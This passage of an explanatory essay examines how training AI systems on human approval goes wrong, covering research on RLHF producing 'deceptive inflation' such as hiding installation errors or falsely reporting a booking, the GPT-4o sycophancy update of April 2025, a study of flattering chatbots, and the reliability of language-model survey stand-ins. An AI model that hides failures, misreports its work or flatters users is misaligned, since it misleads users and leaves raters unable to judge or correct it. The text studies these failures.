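Showing errors is best for the user, but RLHF will teach the assistant to hide them. This can happen even with a sensible rater, whose rating of an empty log would be reasonable if the assistant often skipped jobs. Showing errors would score as well as hiding them only if she thought an empty log was at least two-thirds likely to hide a failure. If she knew that this assistant always tried to install the software, she would recognise that every empty log hid a failure and correctly value the third policy at 2. Lang and colleagues show that this holds generally for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the system behaves,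 but raters are seldom in that position.

They call this failure "deceptive inflation", in which a system looks better by making the rater overestimate it more. The chatbot that announced a successful booking did this. A distrustful rater can cause a different failure, "overjustification", in which a system gives up some real value to keep her from underestimating it. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message, and she assumes silence means the assistant did nothing, it may learn to produce a long log she would rather not read.

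Lang and colleagues proved that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This holds when it is compared with a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best, provided the same events always look the same to the rater.

Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF led to the wrong action every time, while a version given the rater's beliefs led to the right one in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. But nobody knows real raters' beliefs this precisely, and even if developers did, several different sets of values might produce the same ratings.

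### Why approval is weaker evidence when a system models its judges

*Thoughts on Human Models*, a February 2019 essay by Kumar and Garrabrant, argues that having people inspect a finished system for such failures reveals less if the system has learned what people approve of. With Manheim, Garrabrant also wrote the four-part classification of Goodhart effects.

They imagined a very capable AI that designs a public transport system for a new city. Its designers test it on made-up cities, and the plans look good. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about how people judge plans, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what planners like to see, the plan may look good because the AI designed it to. The planners' judgement is then no longer an independent check, because the AI has optimised for it.

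Wen and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much evidence might be lost. Suppose half of the AI's plans are good and the planners approve 80% of the good ones. If they also approve 41% of the bad ones, the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers before RLHF in the first row of the table, about 66% of the approved plans are good. If they approve 65% of the bad ones, the rate after RLHF, only about 55% are good. The overall approval rate rises from about 61% to 73%, so anyone who looked only at approval would think the AI had improved.

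Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past exam papers instead of the subject. The higher the mark, the less it indicates about what the student knows. They acknowledge that avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. If designers keep rejecting and repairing systems until the plans look good, they also select for plans that fool them. But this selection happens much less often than the optimisation inside a system that models its judges, so Kumar and Garrabrant expect its effect to be weaker.

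They also urged caution because a system that can predict people's mistakes is better equipped to manipulate them, and because a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. They therefore wanted more research on AI that works without modelling people, although they didn't consider their arguments decisive. A system with no information about what people want is hard to use for anything they want, and even a set of puzzles contains some information about whoever wrote it. Keeping such information out of chatbots is especially hard because they learn from human writing and then from human ratings.

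### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

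OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail about the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and gave it more recent data.

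Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply wins as long as w is below one-third. If w starts at 0.15, one change that adds 0.1 to it leaves the honest reply ahead, by 7.25 to 6.75, but two such changes put the flattering reply ahead, by 7.05 to 6.95.

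Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI chose to release the model based on the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions.

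The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's A/B tests measure the same kind of clicks, along with direct comparisons and how much people use the model. The expert testers were a more independent check, and their doubts turned out to be justified.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when other measurements looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce known limitations. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training and to let users choose among several personalities. But the people who choose the most agreeable personality may include those it harms most.

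Both explanations come from OpenAI, and neither includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks. The company said only that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. The episode is therefore good evidence that normal checks can miss flattery, but weaker evidence about which change caused it.

### Flattery and willingness to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's flattery changes what people intend to do after a quarrel. Their preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The researchers registered their plans for all three in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

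The researchers first measured how often 11 language models supported what a user had done or proposed to do. Across general requests for advice and disputes between people, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The disputes were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models supported the writer in 51% of cases on average. Even a fairly careful judge would disagree with some of the forum's verdicts, but disagreeing with half is a lot, and the researchers report that the finding held up against other human judges. The models also supported 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

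In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The estimated effects of receiving supportive replies instead of critical ones were:

| | Imagined dispute, varying the tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying the stated source (801 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
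|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A developer who trained on the measures in the last three rows would choose the supportive chatbot every time, although it made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In letters to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

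A warm, human-sounding tone made no significant difference to how participants judged themselves or to their willingness to make amends. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when told it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much. The supportive replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. Participants frequently called the supportive chatbot "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their adviser was more objective were more strongly affected.

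The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. The critical replies may have made people more willing to apologise, so flattery may not account for all of the difference. Cheng and colleagues say they found neutral replies hard to create because people often took them as support. In the live conversations, nobody could check who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured only intentions, after one session, among English speakers in the United States. The 11 models were of GPT-4o's generation, so the rates may not describe newer ones. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, accepted that the experiments establish a causal link but said questions about method and interpretation remain.

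Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers optimise for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. This goes further than OpenAI's plan to give greater weight to long-term satisfaction, which would still measure only the user's view. A man may be satisfied for years with a chatbot that assures him he owes his brother no apology, even if his brother disagrees.

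## Language models in place of survey respondents

Survey researchers can check a language model's simulation of a person against the real person. They ask the model to fill in a questionnaire as that person would, ask the person the same questions, and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues couldn't do this because their simulated users weren't based on real people. Using language models in place of survey respondents is called silicon sampling, and a simulated respondent that represents one real individual is called a digital twin.

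### Demographic profiles, old answers and interviews

The cheapest method is a demographic prompt. A researcher tells the model to answer as, say, a 58-year-old married Methodist from Ohio who left school at 18 and votes Republican. Repeating this for thousands of profiles in the right proportions gives a simulated population. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) recounts that Argyle and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3, using the backgrounds of people in a large American election survey. They reported correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the real responses.

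Digital twins need more information. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), over 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, spending and much else, and the model receives a person's answers before it answers a new question. Other researchers use transcripts of long interviews. Researchers can also retrain the model itself. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this with 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments.

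### Predicting the average effect of a message

Simulated respondents have done best at predicting how much a message or treatment will change people's answers on average. *Large language models can predict results social science experiments* (*Nature*, July 2026) covers 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that GPT-4 was given each study's design and the age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook of made-up participants. The researchers compared its answers across treatments to get a predicted effect for each.

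*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predicted effects and the real ones, which matched or beat human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone doesn't explain it.

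Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also exaggerate effects. Combining their forecasts with the model's was more accurate than using either alone. A second set of studies consisted of 15 "megastudies", which typically test many treatments against each other. The correlations between predicted and real effects were lower in this set, but still comparable to those of pooled experts.

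A model can also forecast an effect directly, without simulating respondents. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, collected such forecasts for 889 effects from 39 papers whose results first came out in 2026. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, and its forecasts were much better than predicting no effect every time.

Effects that differ between people are harder to predict than average effects. *The AI interviewer* summarizes work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. For example, there is an interaction if a message persuades young people but annoys older people. Anyone choosing a different message for each group needs to predict the interactions correctly.

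### Predicting what one person will say

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours, starting with their life story, and the participants also completed surveys. In the 2026 revision, the team used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. They withheld the answers the model had to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

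| Source of the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often change their answers within two weeks, so 79.5% is a more sensible target than 100%. Many descriptions of this project quote an earlier result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own second answers. Such ratios make a simulation sound better than it is, because giving everybody the most common answer would already score 75%. The combined interview and survey simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, while the demographic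 prompt closes about a twentieth.

The participants also played five games with real money, in which they could share it, trust somebody with it or keep it. Every simulation, including those based on interviews, predicted individual choices about as badly as assuming that everybody would make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal how people see themselves but not what they do when money is involved.

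Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. They invited participants from *Twin-2K-500* back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and asked the twins the same questions. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83.

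| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers improved the twins' ranking of people more than the accuracy of their individual predictions. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A demographic prompt might predict 3 for both, while the twins predict 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the twins' predictions rank the two correctly.

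The twins did not predict averages well either. Their average answer typically differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations, about as far off as a poll of eight or ten randomly chosen people would be. Polling more people would reduce the poll's error, but adding twins wouldn't reduce theirs, because it comes from the model.

The difference between the two projects comes partly from what the researchers asked. The interviews in Park's study contained the answer to about one scored question in ten, and a basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng's twins were asked about new situations, involving subjects like luxury goods and hiring algorithms, and the participants' earlier answers may have contained little relevant information. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do noticeably better in Peng's tests. But Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's checks and got a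 more encouraging result. Their simulations based on demographics agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person than with the actual person (75% against 61%), while those based on interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the actual person (73% against 64%).

### Disagreement, minorities and change

A simulated population can have the right average and still misrepresent the people in it. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate its feelings towards 11 social and political groups. Its averages were close to those of a real election survey. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) summarises the study as showing that simulated answers can misrepresent how much people vary, both overall and within subgroups.

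Later work mostly finds that simulated answers vary too little. Peng's twins varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes. In Park's study, the spread of answers was 70% of the real spread with demographic prompts and 87% with interviews and surveys. The simulated people were also too consistent. The average correlation between answers to two different questions was 0.12 among real people, 0.36 with demographic prompts and 0.21 with interviews and surveys. The simulations therefore include too few people with unusual combinations of traits and views, such as churchgoing hunters who want higher taxes.

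*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured how closely simulated respondents match real ones by finding, for each real respondent, the simulated one with the most similar full set of answers. It compared six language models with a crude method that draws each answer separately, using the percentages of real respondents who chose each option, as if a person's views on different questions were unrelated. All six models did worse than this method under the main settings.

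Simulations are more accurate for some groups than others. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), a study in Singapore, found simulated respondents more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Pew Research Center says studies have found Republican views harder to simulate than Democratic ones, but the *Nature* study's predictions were somewhat more accurate for Republican samples. Richer information may help, since in Park's study it narrowed the accuracy gaps by education and income until they were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people themselves answered.

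Opinions also change after a model's training ends. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report simulated results within about two percentage points of real polls on approval of Donald Trump and voting intentions for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. But the pattern is what one would expect if the model draws on polls in its training data. Simulations are also least needed on questions that are already widely polled. Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich quoted by taz, fears a degenerative process in which simulated results become the data for later simulations.

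### Choosing whatever simulated people like best

Simulated respondents already judge policies as well as answer polls. In *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulated adults with different skills evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. A ministry could go further and use best-of-n sampling with simulated citizens in place of the reward model. A model would write a thousand versions of a policy or slogan, the simulated citizens would rate them all, and the ministry would adopt the highest-rated version.

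A brief search found no experiments that picked a winner this way and then tried it on new people. The *Nature* study comes fairly close, because it used its archives to assess how well predictions could choose between treatments that real people had already received. GPT-4 could often tell the more effective treatments from the less effective ones. But researchers had written the treatments in advance, so nobody had searched for ones that GPT-4 would overrate.

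Upworthy, a website that tested rival headlines on its readers, also provides some evidence. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) reports that a panel of ten simulated personas ranked the headlines less accurately than a single prompt for a generic reader. One group found that raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect in the Upworthy data, while another found that simulated readers overstated the effects of rewriting headlines. Dividing every prediction by two won't correct the errors if they go in both directions.

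*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) compared how real and artificial participants responded to messages promoting environmentally friendly behaviour. The average score on a measure of consumption rose by about 0.02 among real participants, and by 0.14 and 0.25 among two kinds of artificial participant. The researchers had not expected people's reports of their own behaviour to change. They suspect that the artificial participants were biased towards socially desirable answers.

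The harm such errors do depends on their type. If a simulation doubles every effect, the best message still ranks first, though a ministry that expects six extra points of support and gets three may have wasted its money. Random errors are also tolerable. If true and predicted effects follow bell curves with correlation r, the highest-rated of 100 messages will on average be about 2.5r standard deviations better than a typical one, which is 2.1 when r is 0.85 and 0.75 when r is 0.3. But a correlation measured across many different experiments overstates what to expect when comparing versions of one slogan, because these differ much less from each other.

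Judging from Vivalt's figures, the forecast errors probably don't follow a bell curve. With a median error of 0.054, a bell curve would give a root-mean-square error of about 0.08, but the actual one is about 0.15, so a few forecasts must be very wrong. Some of that error may come from noise in the experiments or differences between studies. A ministry that picks the largest predicted effect out of a thousand is still likely to pick one of the bad forecasts.

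Biases that favour a certain kind of option are even worse. Peng's twins expressed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, less concern about targeted advertising and more support for regulating fees than their human counterparts did. They also correctly answered factual questions that people got wrong. A ministry that used them to choose a recruitment system would be biased towards the automated one, and the twins might respond better to a leaflet full of statistics than its human readers would.

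Too little variation among simulated respondents can also change which option wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everybody gives one housing plan 60 out of 100, while a second plan gets 70 from four-fifths of residents and 10 from the fifth who would lose their homes. The first plan wins by 60 to 58. If the simulation raises that fifth's score to 40, closer to everyone else's, the second plan wins by 64 to 60. Simulated customers already have this fault. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* cites a finding that they voice half as much resistance as real people who don't buy.

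A simulation can even show an effect that an experiment on people does not. One experiment in Park's study had no significant effect on people, but simulations based on demographics showed a clear positive effect and those based on surveys showed a negative one. Simulations based on interviews correctly showed no significant effect.

Some developers go beyond choosing among finished messages and train a model to persuade simulated listeners. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examines the undesirable behaviour that can result, and notes that its simulated listeners may not respond as real people would. More accurate simulations would fix that problem, but they would also be more useful to people who want to spread harmful messages. The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination,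 and Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone pick the most harmful ones.

### Why researchers use them, and how they check

A ten-minute survey of 1,000 people can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, on AM 920 The Answer, and fewer people now answer surveys. Simulated respondents are much cheaper and don't get tired. Researchers can ask them about situations that would distress real people, or test twenty wordings before paying for a human survey. Advocates quoted in Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* argue that social scientists need tools that keep pace with technology and society.

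Good twins save less money. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, or about $63,000 for all 1,052, which makes sense mainly if researchers reuse the twins for many questions. Shorter interviews might be enough, since they also found that a randomly chosen fifth of each interview gave 67.1% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for the whole. Simulation is also attractive because it could cover people who rarely answer surveys. But Bickley expects stand-ins to be least reliable for marginalised communities and people who are poorly represented online, and these are often the people pollsters struggle to reach.

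Most proposed safeguards involve asking some real people. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* advises researchers to trust the simulation, correct it or abandon it, depending on what human evidence they have for the question. Looking realistic is not enough reason to trust a simulation, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) indicates.

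The simplest correction measures the twins' error on a small sample and subtracts it from the large sample's estimate. Suppose 62% of 10,000 twins support a new tax. Researchers also ask 400 real people, and 55% support it, compared with 64% of those people's twins. The twins overstate support by nine percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 53%. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) examines when methods of this type improve precision and how to divide a budget between people and predictions. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to experiments, using a model to predict each participant's answer with and without the treatment.

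After such a correction, the twins add more the better they predict individuals' answers. With unlimited twins and the best possible weighting, a survey of n real people gives about as precise an estimate as a survey of n/(1 − r²) people without twins, where r is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. At a correlation of 0.6, 1,000 people plus the twins would be equivalent to about 1,560 people. At the 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found, they are equivalent to only about 1,040, and the saving would hardly cover the cost of building the twins.

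A correction measured on ordinary options may not hold for the winner of a large search, since the search favours options that the simulation gets unusually wrong. A ministry would therefore need to test the winning slogan on people who had no part in choosing it, preferably including enough of the residents who stand to lose. It should also tell the public which answers came from people. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, proposes a framework for such disclosure and principles for evaluation and human oversight. Pew has experimented with simulated respondents but doesn't report their answers as public opinion. It thinks the simulations may improve, but says that the point of polling is to ask real people what they think.
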